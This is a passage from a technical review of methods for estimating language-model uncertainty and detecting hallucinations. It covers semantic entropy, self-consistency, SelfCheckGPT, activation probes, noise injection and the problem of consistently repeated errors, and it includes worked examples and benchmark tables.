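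They also prove that no score computed from $p$ alone can distinguish the two. Take any distribution $p$ over $K$ answers. If the true distribution matches $p$, the epistemic term is zero. If instead the only right answer is the one the model rates lowest, $p$ gives that answer a probability of at most $1/K$, so the epistemic term is at least $\log K$. The score is the same in both cases because it depends only on $p$. When a question has a single right answer, however, the spread of a model's answers does track its epistemic uncertainty. Most published tests use such questions, which helps explain why existing methods have done well on them. On two datasets of questions with several right answers, Tomov and colleagues found that these methods did little better than chance.

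To separate the two, a method has to draw on something besides $p$. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, start from a student in an exam. A student who doesn't know the answer can improve a guess by peeking at a neighbor's paper, while an expert gains nothing from it. For a possible answer $y$, they compute

$$V(y) = p(y)\,\big[\,p(y \mid y) - p(y)\,\big],$$

where $p(y \mid y)$ is the probability of $y$ after the model has seen someone else give $y$. For a coin known to be fair, a glimpse of one toss changes nothing and $V$ is zero. After one head in two tosses, $V$ is 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.50) = 0.05, and after twenty in forty it is about 0.006. In this example, then, low weight and high epistemic uncertainty amount to the same thing, and both show up in how far one more observation moves the answer.

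The guarantee requires researchers to train the model on pairs of independent answers to each question, such as labels from two experts, and the model has to be calibrated on those pairs. They showed that this works for ambiguous images, an artificial language task and a navigation task, but developers don't train ordinary chat models this way.

### Asking again with an earlier answer in the prompt

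In 2024, Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed a way to run a similar check on an existing model, by feeding its own answers back to it. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the method, known as iterative prompting, and compare it with others. The simplest version asks the question and collects an answer $y_1$, then asks again with $y_1$ in the prompt and collects $y_2$. After many such pairs, it compares how often each pair occurs with how often it would occur if the second answer ignored the first:

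$$I = \sum_{y_1,\,y_2} p(y_1,y_2)\,\log\frac{p(y_1,y_2)}{p(y_1)\,p(y_2)}.$$

If a model names heat, fuel or oxygen at random whatever the prompt already contains, $I$ is zero, and the method correctly treats the variation as aleatoric. Now suppose a model with no record of Thorley's birthday picks evenly among four dates. Once a date is in the prompt, the model repeats it 70% of the time and gives each of the other three 10% of the time. $I$ is then about 0.45, which correctly indicates missing knowledge.

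As Staliūnaitė and colleagues point out, this assumes that context doesn't affect the model's distribution of answers when uncertainty is aleatoric. That assumption can easily fail. A model that has learned the fire triangle perfectly may name a different component when "heat" is in the prompt. If it always avoids repetition, $I$ is about 0.41, almost the same as for the unknown birthday. A model that copies whatever is in the prompt would also get a high score, for reasons that have little to do with knowledge.

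Their comparison gives little sign that iterative prompting isolates epistemic uncertainty. A score that did so should react less to ambiguous questions than an ordinary measure of spread, such as semantic entropy, which measures spread over meanings. When they used each score to pick out the ambiguous questions in one dataset, both had an AUROC of 0.54 on Llama-3.1-8B, so neither reacted much and the more elaborate iterative prompting had no visible advantage.

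### Adding noise to the network

A second approach changes the network instead of the prompt. Like Cen and colleagues' extrapolation uncertainty, it looks for disagreement among the models that the same training could have produced. But retraining a large model hundreds of times to check one answer is impractical.

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection*, imitate those alternative models with random noise. Before each answer, they draw a new set of small random numbers, which they add to the activations in roughly the top third of the model's layers as it generates the answer. This has about the same effect as slightly altering some of the model's weights. The noise stays the same throughout an answer, so each answer comes from one altered model. They also sample tokens at a temperature of 0.5, which in their view captures aleatoric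 uncertainty. After ten answers, they measure the spread and flag the question if it is wide.

Liu and colleagues tested six small models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, adding noise raised AUROC by about 0.02 to 0.07. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, went from 0.765 to 0.827. On the general-knowledge questions of TriviaQA, every gain was below 0.02, and for one model it was almost zero. Liu and colleagues suggest that mathematics benefits more because uncertainty builds up over several steps of reasoning. That is plausible, but it means the method helps least with factual claims that could be checked against a written record.

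The method relies on the strong assumption that adding noise produces models that stand in for those the training data allow. The researchers chose noise that was simple to generate and tuned its size on held-out questions, but they did not show that the altered models fit the training data as well as the original did. The tests also can't show that noise separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, because the datasets mostly contain questions with one accepted answer. A higher AUROC on these datasets only means that the combined score detects errors better. Outsiders can't use the method on closed models because it needs access to the activations.

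When a question has several right answers, disagreement among even a perfect collection of alternative models would not reliably measure epistemic uncertainty. Tomov and colleagues imagine a group of models that disagree as much as possible because each is certain of a different answer. If all those answers are right and equally common, the average of the models' predictions matches the true distribution exactly, and the group's epistemic uncertainty is zero.

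### Work from 2026

Some newer methods compare answers from several models. *Uncovering Confident Failures* puts the same question to a few models of similar size and measures epistemic uncertainty as the gap between how similar the answers are across models and how similar they are within one model. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) does the same. This approach can detect when a model always gives the same wrong answer, provided that the other models don't make the same mistake, which they may well do if they learned from the same web pages.

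Other researchers address ambiguity directly. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that ambiguity distorts uncertainty scores in opposite directions. If a question has many valid answers, the scores rise even though the model is doing well. If a question is underspecified, a model tends to give a generic reply that fits several readings, and the scores stay low even though the question's meaning is still unclear. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) therefore looks for ambiguity in the possible readings of a question rather than in the answers. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate whether a question is ambiguous, then used separate error predictors for ambiguous and unambiguous questions. This improved error prediction across the model families they tried, even on TriviaQA, where they estimated that about 16% of questions are ambiguous. Their method requires questions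 already labeled as ambiguous or unambiguous.

### The birthday and the Great Wall

These methods have a fair chance of detecting that a model never retained Agnes Thorley's birthday, because its answers vary, an earlier answer influences the next one, and noise shifts them further. A model that did retain the one page giving the date is a harder case, because it may answer 9 May 1843 every time, with or without noise, and so appear to have no epistemic uncertainty.

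The belief would still rest on little evidence. Suppose the register is right about such dates 95% of the time. If a second, equally reliable and independent register gave 10 May, the probability of 9 May would fall to just under one half. If twenty independent registers had given 9 May, the same contradiction would hardly matter. Adding a contradicting source to the prompt, as Li and colleagues did with coin tosses, might therefore reveal that a belief rests on little evidence when repeated questioning does not. This would work only if the model weighted stored facts according to the evidence for them, and the coin experiments cast doubt on that.

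The claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon appears to have a lot of evidence behind it because so many pages repeat it. Pages that copy one another add little evidence, just as a thousand photocopies of a record of 64 coin tosses don't make 64,000 tosses, but a model trained on the copies has no obvious way to tell that they are copies. Suppose the model gives "visible" a probability of 0.99 and the true answer a probability of 0.01. By the definition of Tomov and colleagues, the epistemic uncertainty is then −log 0.01, or about 4.6. Yet all the measurements would come out near zero, because the model's answers barely vary, including an earlier answer of "visible" in the prompt only reinforces that answer, and a little noise is unlikely to change an answer that the training data repeated so often.

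Tomov and colleagues prove that when questions have single answers, a model with good overall accuracy can't be confidently wrong very often. But that bound covers the whole set of questions and doesn't identify which ones the model gets confidently wrong. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* concludes that most current methods measure a model's consistency with itself and can't detect answers that are stable but wrong. In the Great Wall example, a count of independent sources would help, but the model's answers don't provide one.

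## Agreement among repeated answers: self-consistency and semantic entropy

A model that has learned a fact should give the same answer nearly every time it is asked, while a model that is guessing should give different answers. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, use the capital of France as an example. A model that has learned it answers Paris each time, while one that hasn't might answer Naples, Rome and Berlin. This check can be done without knowing the right answer, but it can fail because a model can also repeat the same wrong answer every time.

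### Majority voting

Researchers first used repeated answers to improve accuracy. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models write out their reasoning on school mathematics problems. They sampled 40 solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer, a method they called "self-consistency".

In one problem, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip and stops twice, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end. How far apart are the stops? When Google's PaLM-540B always chose the most likely next token, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, one by calculating 60 − 20 − 15 and the other by calculating 45 − 20. Wang and colleagues reasoned that correct solutions, even when their steps differ, agree on the final answer more often than incorrect ones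 do.

On the GSM8K mathematics problems, voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability of its solution did not help, giving 74.1%. The model assigned about the same probability to correct and incorrect solutions.

Wang and colleagues also noticed that accuracy was higher when more of the samples agreed with the winning answer, and suggested using this share as an estimate of uncertainty. It is now a common confidence score, also called self-consistency:

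$$C = \frac{\text{number of samples that give the most common answer}}{\text{number of samples}}.$$

If 30 of 40 samples say 25 miles, $C$ is 0.75.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested how well this score predicts correctness. Participants in a graduate computer science course collected 265,000 answers from three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, asking each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The rank correlation between $C$ and the correctness of the majority answer was 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME, where 0 means no relation. The answer format probably explains part of the difference. With only four options, the most common answer always gets at least a quarter of the votes, and two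 wrong solutions are much more likely to reach the same answer than when there are a thousand possible answers.

High agreement was not a reliable sign of a correct answer either. GPT-4.1, the top model of the three, gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples on 77% of the GPQA questions. The majority answer to those questions was wrong 48% of the time.

### Comparing a passage with its own resamples

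Voting works only when a program can match answers exactly, such as numbers or lettered options. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) extended the idea to whole passages. They had GPT-3 write a Wikipedia-style passage about a person, then sampled 20 more passages from the same prompt at temperature 1. They scored each sentence of the first passage from 0 to 1, with higher scores for sentences that the other 20 passages supported less.

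SelfCheckGPT tested five ways to compare a sentence with the sampled passages. The most accurate was to ask a language model whether each passage supports the sentence. The score is the share of "no" answers, so a sentence that 4 of the 20 passages support gets 0.8. The method that needed the least computation was to count words in the samples and find which word in the sentence appears least often. The other three used an entailment classifier, a measure of sentence similarity, and automatically generated multiple-choice questions.

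Annotators checked all 1,908 sentences in 238 passages and found 27% fully accurate. Manakul and colleagues measured how well each method picked out the accurate sentences, using the area under the precision–recall curve, on which random scoring would get 27 out of 100. GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 54, word counting 58, the entailment classifier 66 and the language-model judge 67. The judge's ratings of whole passages had a correlation with the annotators' ratings of 0.78 with 20 samples and 0.76 with 4. The correlation was 0.86 when the judge compared each sentence with the opening paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article instead of the resamples.

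These methods differ in how they treat missing information. If a sampled passage doesn't mention where someone went to school, the language-model judge will probably classify a sentence about the school as unsupported, even if it's true. The entailment version weighs only entailment against contradiction and ignores the classifier's "neutral" category, so omissions matter less.

### The semantic entropy algorithm

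OATML computes semantic entropy, the spread of a model's answers over different meanings, in four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question, typically ten at temperature 1.
2. Sort them into clusters. Take each answer in turn and compare it with the first answer in every existing cluster. If each entails the other, given the question, put the new answer in that cluster. If it matches none, start a new cluster with it.
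3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster $c$ to get $P(c)$, and rescale these so that they sum to 1.
4. Compute the entropy:

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_c P(c)\ln P(c).$$

Two answers are equivalent only if each entails the other. "It opened on 12 June 1908" entails "It opened in 1908", but the second doesn't entail the first. The comparison has to include the question because "Paris" asserts a full claim only as a reply to a question such as "What is the capital of France?"

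Suppose someone asks ten times when the Tannery Footbridge opened. Six answers say 1908, three say 1911 and one says 1897. If every answer counts equally, the clusters have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and

$$\mathrm{SE} = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.$$

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Ten answers that all date the Forth Bridge to 1890 form one cluster with probability 1, so their entropy is 0. Ten answers with ten different meanings have an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

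Entropy uses more of the information in the answers than the winning share does. If six answers give 1908 and the other four each give a different year, $C$ is still 0.6, but the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.23.

An entropy computed over exact wordings would mislead. Suppose a model has four equally likely ways of saying that the Forth Bridge opened on 4 March 1890. The entropy of the wordings is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the model instead has a single phrasing but fills in one of four dates at random, the entropy of the wordings is again 1.39. Semantic entropy is 0 in the first case and 1.39 in the second. In general,

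$$H(\text{wordings}) = H(\text{meanings}) + \sum_c P(c)\,H(\text{wordings within } c),$$

and the last term is only the model's freedom of phrasing, which has nothing to do with whether its claim is right.

Step 3 needs token probabilities, but OATML's "discrete" version needs only the text of the answers. It replaces $P(c)$ with the share of answers that fall in cluster $c$, as in the footbridge example. In OATML's tests, it performed about as well as the standard version. It also avoids the standard version's adjustment for length, which averages log-probabilities per token. OATML concedes that this averaging has little theoretical justification.

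A small sample tends to make the entropy look too low. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) cites a finding that both versions have this bias. For the birthday spread evenly over 366 dates, the true value is about 5.9, but ten answers can't give an estimate above 2.30. That hardly matters for a detector, because 2.30 is already high enough to flag. Small amounts of uncertainty are easier to miss. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, ten samples will all match about 35% of the time, and five samples about 59% of the time.

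The clustering can also fail by separating correct answers that differ in detail. OATML asked a Llama 2 model when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers said 1998 and others 1 October 1998, both correct. Because the year doesn't entail the date, the algorithm put them in separate clusters and flagged the answer as a likely confabulation.

### How well semantic entropy detects errors

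OATML published an earlier version of the method in 2023 and its main results in *Nature* in June 2024. It tested the method on five sets of questions: trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), life sciences (BioASQ), real Google searches (NQ-Open) and arithmetic word problems (SVAMP). Some of these sets come with reference passages, which OATML withheld because the models made too few errors when given them. Six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, answered 400 test questions from each set in single sentences, and GPT-4 marked their answers against the reference answers.

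| Method | What it draws on | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Meanings of ten answers | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model's probability that its answer is true, given its other answers and some marked examples | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings | Token probabilities of ten answers | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A probe trained on answers marked right or wrong | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy scored highest even though it used no labeled examples, and its average score stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. The probe did worse when OATML tested it on a different set of questions from the one it was trained on, and in practice the questions usually do differ.

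The test counted every wrong answer, including those a model gives repeatedly, which semantic entropy isn't designed to catch. OATML therefore treats 0.79 as a lower bound on how well the method detects answers that vary arbitrarily, such as when a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right mutation and sometimes a neighboring one. But users face both kinds of error, and a score of 0.79 means that in about one in five pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the wrong one gets the lower entropy. The score also depends on the mix of questions. With five samples per question, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

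Newer scores use information that is lost when answers are clustered, and Staliūnaitė and colleagues describe two of them. CoCoA multiplies a confidence term for the model's top answer by that answer's average difference from the samples. Semantic Energy uses the raw token scores, before they are converted to probabilities, so ten identical answers don't necessarily score zero.

### Checking a biography claim by claim

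A biography contains many claims, and two biographies of the same person will differ even if both are accurate. Resampling each sentence has the same problem, because the new sentence may cover the person's family when the old one covered their career. OATML's solution was to generate questions that each claim would answer.

GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. A language model split the biographies into 150 claims, and the researchers judged 45 of them false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer. A claim that Agnes Thorley was born on 9 May 1843 would lead to questions such as "When was Agnes Thorley born?" GPT-4 then answered each question three times. For each question, OATML computed the discrete semantic entropy of the three answers and the original claim, then averaged the results over the six questions.

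The entailment test had to be looser here. Two answers counted as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other, which would group "1998" with "1 October 1998". If more than half of the answers contained a refusal phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", OATML set the uncertainty to the maximum, because repeated refusals could otherwise look like perfect agreement.

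The method had a higher AUROC than two baselines: asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true, and a version of P(True). OATML reports that poorly aimed questions caused most of the method's errors. The method also requires a lot of computation. With 18 new answers per claim and about seven claims per biography, checking one short biography takes around 130 extra answers, plus the entailment checks.

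### Predicting the spread from a single pass

Sampling five to ten answers takes about five to ten times as much compute as sampling one, so researchers have tried to predict the result from a single answer. Kossen and colleagues, also at OATML, sampled ten answers to each training question, computed the semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. They then trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, to predict that label from the model's activations on one answer. Nobody has to mark the training answers right or wrong, so any collection of questions will do.

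The probes predicted high or low entropy with AUROCs of roughly 0.7 to 0.95. They did nearly as well using activations from the end of the question, before the model began its answer, so a system could decline a question or start a search without first writing a reply. Kossen and colleagues also checked that the probes respond to information in the prompt. When they added the relevant passage to TriviaQA questions, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions fell too.

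The type of question explains some of the highest scores. BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions, whose answers can have few different meanings, so a probe can do well on it just by recognizing such questions.

The entropy probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained directly on correctness when the test and training questions came from the same dataset. On new datasets they did better, with average AUROCs 0.02 to 0.11 higher, depending on the model. Kossen and colleagues suggest that semantic uncertainty is easier to read from a model's activations because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness depends on the outside world. The probes still did worse than sampling ten answers.

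In *SPANUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) predict a separate uncertainty score for each part of an answer. Their example is the sentence "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901", where the year should be 1903. A single score would blend the right and wrong parts, but SpanUQ gives "Polish physicist" an uncertainty of 0.08, "the Nobel Prize" 0.12 and "1901" 0.81. A program could then check only the year, or highlight it for the reader.

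To create the training labels, they sampled 20 further responses to each of 20,000 prompts. A language model judged whether each response supported, contradicted or did not mention each claim in the original answer. The label is

$$u = \frac{\text{contradicting responses}}{\text{supporting responses} + \text{contradicting responses}},$$

so silence counts neither way. A probe with about 25 million parameters then learned to find the spans and predict $u$ from the model's activations in one pass. Across five open models, each with its own probe, the AUROC was 0.908 to 0.944.

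Those figures show only how well the probe predicts disagreement among samples, because $u$ doesn't measure truth. Zhang and colleagues separately had people check 2,000 spans. The error rate rose from 5.8% among the spans with the lowest $u$ to 87.6% among those with the highest, but 22.3% of the spans with high $u$ were correct. Discarding the fifth of the spans that the probe rated most uncertain cut the human-judged error rate from 18.6% to 10.5%. Using SelfCheckGPT's scores instead cut it only to 16.1%. That comparison is a little unfair to SelfCheckGPT, because Zhang and colleagues gave every span in a response the same SelfCheckGPT score, while the original method scores each sentence.

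Like the entropy probes, SpanUQ works only with access to a model's activations.

### Reasoning models and the cost of samples

OATML writes in a blog post about its method that about five samples are plenty, and that the full process takes roughly ten times as much computation as a plain answer. If a model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, it has to generate that reasoning again for every extra sample.

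*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* tested three mid-sized open reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, on 17 sets of questions, and allowed up to 60,000 tokens per sample. It compared the agreement score $C$ with the confidence that the models stated and with the average of the two. These are the average AUROCs:

| Signal | Samples | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities and other |
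|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 5 | 0.761 | 0.732 | 0.693 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Two samples can only match or differ, so $C$ is either 1 or 0.5. An AUROC of 0.666 then means the samples matched 33 percentage points more often when the chosen answer was right than when it was wrong. Agreement can't rank the questions on which both samples match, but stated confidence can. This helps explain why two samples with both signals beat eight samples with either signal alone.

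Long reasoning seems to make agreement less informative. For the same total number of tokens, agreement separated right from wrong answers much better when gpt-oss-20b reasoned briefly than when it reasoned at length. During long reasoning, the model may already rule out alternatives that would otherwise appear as differences between samples. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that reasoning also makes a model's errors more consistent. In a smaller, exploratory check on three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, Ding found high agreement alongside frequent errors, as in GPT-4.1.

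### Questions with several right answers

When answers about the fire triangle are split equally among heat, fuel and oxygen, their semantic entropy is about 1.10. The invented footbridge dates have a lower entropy of 0.90, so any threshold that flags them also flags these correct answers. OATML says its analysis doesn't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

Part of the problem is the clustering, which treats any two answers that don't entail each other as conflicting. "Heat is one component" and "oxygen is one component" are different claims, but they don't conflict. A method that counts contradictions, as SpanUQ's labels do, should not penalize either. Asking for all three components can also help, because a model that has learned them will list the same three each time, and the entropy falls to zero.

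Unclear questions need a different remedy. Manakul and colleagues use two prompts to explain why token probabilities carry information about facts. A model will confidently complete "Lionel Messi is a" with "footballer", while many continuations of "John Smith is a" are about equally likely. But thousands of people are called John Smith, so the spread would remain even if the model had learned all their professions. *From Answers to Interpretations* shows that when each reading of a question leads to exactly one answer, and different readings to different answers, the spread of the answers is just the spread of the readings. Asking which John Smith the user means is then simpler. The paper does not cover questions like the one about the fire triangle, which are clear but have several valid answers.

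### An obscure birth date

Agnes Thorley's birthday has one right answer, so it suits the method better. If the model never retained the date, the entropy of ten answers will probably be close to 2.30. A model may also decline to answer. The program needs something like OATML's rule for refusals, because otherwise ten replies of "unknown" would get the same score as ten correct dates.

The model may have retained part of the fact. If all ten answers give the year 1843 but each names a different day, the entropy of the full date is 2.30, while the entropy for a question about the year alone would be 0. The method can therefore distinguish the stable year from the unstable day, but only if someone splits the claim first. SpanUQ splits the claim automatically when it treats the year as its own span.

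If the model retained the date from its single source and repeats it every time, the entropy is 0, the same as for the Forth Bridge. The published tests provide little evidence about such cases. Manakul and colleagues chose people from the longest fifth of the Wikipedia articles in their collection to avoid very obscure ones, and everyone in OATML's biographies had a Wikipedia page.

### What agreement measures

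Taking more samples makes an agreement score a more precise estimate of how the model distributes its answers. As the number of samples grows, $C$ approaches the probability that the model gives its most common answer, and discrete semantic entropy approaches the spread of the model's probabilities over meanings. Neither quantity measures the evidence for an answer or whether the answer is true.

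Both also depend on the sampling settings and the prompt. In the customer-service example from the first section, two samples from the same model match about 32% of the time at temperature 2 and about 76% at temperature 0.5. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* cites an experiment by Ding in which shuffling the options of multiple-choice questions lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%. Part of the earlier agreement had been on a position in the list, which resampling the original prompt could not have revealed. Agreement measures how stable an answer's meaning is when the same model answers again with the same prompt and settings.

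## Errors that a model repeats every time

Semantic entropy is zero whenever a model gives the same answer every time, whether that answer is right or wrong. Sebastian Farquhar, first author on the *Nature* paper about the method, acknowledged this in the University of Oxford's press release, *Major research into 'hallucinating' generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

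In the paper, OATML sets aside three kinds of error that can produce stable wrong answers: misconceptions learned from bad training data, falsehoods told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. It also infers from its results that unstable answers were a main kind of error at the time. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh and Shokri (2026) examined detectors more broadly and concluded that they detect consistency rather than correctness.

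### Self-consistent and inconsistent errors

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) devised a test for the distinction. A model first answers a question by always taking its most likely next token. If the answer is wrong, they sample 15 more at temperature 0.5 and use an entailment classifier to compare the meanings of all 16 answers. They call the error self-consistent if all the answers mean the same thing and inconsistent otherwise.

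Requiring all 15 samples to agree is a strict rule. A model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time will repeat it in all 15 samples only about 46% of the time, so more than half of such errors count as inconsistent. The low temperature has the opposite effect, making more errors count as consistent. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model says the Great Wall is visible from the Moon in 80% of its answers, and that the choice depends on a single token. All 15 samples would repeat the myth about 4% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the model would give that answer 94% of the time, and all 15 samples would repeat it about 40% of the time. The number of self-consistent errors therefore depends partly on the number of samples and the temperature, which makes counts from different studies hard to compare.

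Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors, which a model repeats every time, and inconsistent errors, which vary between samples. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion, using questions from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many or slightly more self-consistent errors. If a small model makes 80 inconsistent errors and 20 self-consistent ones, and a larger model makes 20 of each, resampling can help with four-fifths of the small model's errors but only half of the larger model's.

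All nine models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for the largest models now in use. However, Ding's classroom data on the GPT-4.1 family is consistent with it. Participants wrote their own prompts, and several often tested the same question. On 14% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 mini was confidently wrong for every participant who tried them. For the larger GPT-4.1, the figure was 28%.

To compare detectors, Tan and colleagues built separate test sets for the two kinds of error, with equal numbers of errors in each. The table shows the range of AUROCs across four models and both sets of questions. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true.

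| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy fails to detect self-consistent errors almost by definition. If every such error has an entropy of zero, none can score higher than a correct answer, and at most they tie. If 90% of correct answers also have an entropy of zero, the AUROC is 0.45, because ties count as half. This is below chance because the other 10% of correct answers have higher entropy than any of the errors.

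The drop for probes is more informative, because the definition does not require it. Even the model's activations seem to contain less information about these errors, although a probe still does much better than guessing.

### A second model as verifier

Tan and colleagues' remedy is a cross-model probe. A second model, the verifier, reads the question and the first model's answer. One probe estimates from the verifier's activations how likely the answer is to be wrong, and another does the same from the first model's activations. The final score is a weighted average:

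$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{own}} + \lambda\,s_{\text{verifier}}.$$

They chose the weight $\lambda$ that worked best on a separate set of questions. The verifier reads each answer once and generates no text, so using it takes much less compute than sampling ten more answers.

On self-consistent errors, adding the verifier raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.10 when the probes were trained on the other dataset, and by 0.01 to 0.08 when they were trained on the same one. The gain depended on the verifier. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to SciQ questions, its own probe scored 0.825. A probe on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.813, but the two together reached 0.845, so each must have captured information the other missed. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.874 alone and 0.879 in combination. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best value of $\lambda$ was 1, so the first model's probe added nothing.

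Much of the gain from a large verifier may therefore come from its greater knowledge. Anyone who can run a 70-billion-parameter model to check a 7-billion-parameter one could ask the larger model the question instead.

The idea for the cross-model probe came from comparing two models' mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. That is encouraging, but the comparison covers one pair of models in one direction, and Llama, at five times the size of Qwen, probably answered many of the questions correctly.

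### Probes and common misconceptions

On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy with Qwen2-7B, compared with 0.64 for P(True) and 0.94 for a probe. Across the four models compared, semantic entropy scored 0.55 to 0.60 and the probes scored 0.80 to 0.94.

The probes had an easier task than a detector would have in use, because they classified the correct and incorrect answers supplied with each benchmark question rather than answers the models had written. Their advantage also disappeared on three other datasets of ordinary questions, where P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 on Qwen2-7B and a simple classifier based on activations scored 0.91 to 0.97.

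The probes also transferred poorly when trained only on TruthfulQA, averaging 0.39 to 0.66 on other datasets, depending on the model. Training on several datasets raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the instruction-tuned models. A probe can thus detect misconceptions that resampling misses, but it needs varied training examples already labeled true or false.

### Asking in different words

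Resampling repeats the same prompt, so it can't show whether a different wording would have produced the right answer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026) tests this by asking each question in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and five sampling settings. None of these variants adds a hint. If the model's original answer is wrong, the question gets one of three labels:

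- Semantic illusion, if at least one variant produces the correct answer.
- Expressed uncertainty, if no variant produces the correct answer but the model admits uncertainty on at least one.
- Confabulation, if the model gives a wrong answer to every variant without admitting uncertainty.

The first name comes from psychology. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know the ark was Noah's.

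The researchers applied the labels to TriviaQA and SimpleQA questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly. They used two schemes, one in which every instruction asked only for an answer and another that added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. They then ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The miss rates below are averages over the seven detectors that rely on uncertainty.

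| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions, answers only | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Share of questions, "I don't know" invited | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Missed by detectors, answers only | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Missed by detectors, "I don't know" invited | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |

The invitation to admit uncertainty moved most of the persistent errors into the "expressed uncertainty" column. This is hopeful, but a single "I don't know" on any variant of a question is enough to change its label. The drop from 36% to 4% shows that the models can admit uncertainty on most of these questions when invited to, but not that they would do so for a user who simply asks the question.

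The criterion for the "semantic illusion" label is just as loose, because one correct answer is enough. A model that guesses correctly 2% of the time would have about a 45% chance of at least one correct answer in 30 independent tries. The paper takes a correct answer as a sign that the knowledge is accessible, but some of these answers may be luck. It acknowledges that adding more variants can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse.

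The detectors missed about half of the persistent errors that remained after the invitation, but this share varied widely between methods (standard deviation 33.5 percentage points). These errors are rare. At the average rates, 1,000 wrongly answered questions would include 40 confabulations, of which the detectors would miss about 20, and 640 semantic illusions, of which they would miss about 230. Most of the errors they miss would therefore be ones that some other wording could have corrected.

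Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that use a model's activations detected confabulations best. Those that rely on stated uncertainty did worst, because a confabulation by definition contains no hedge.

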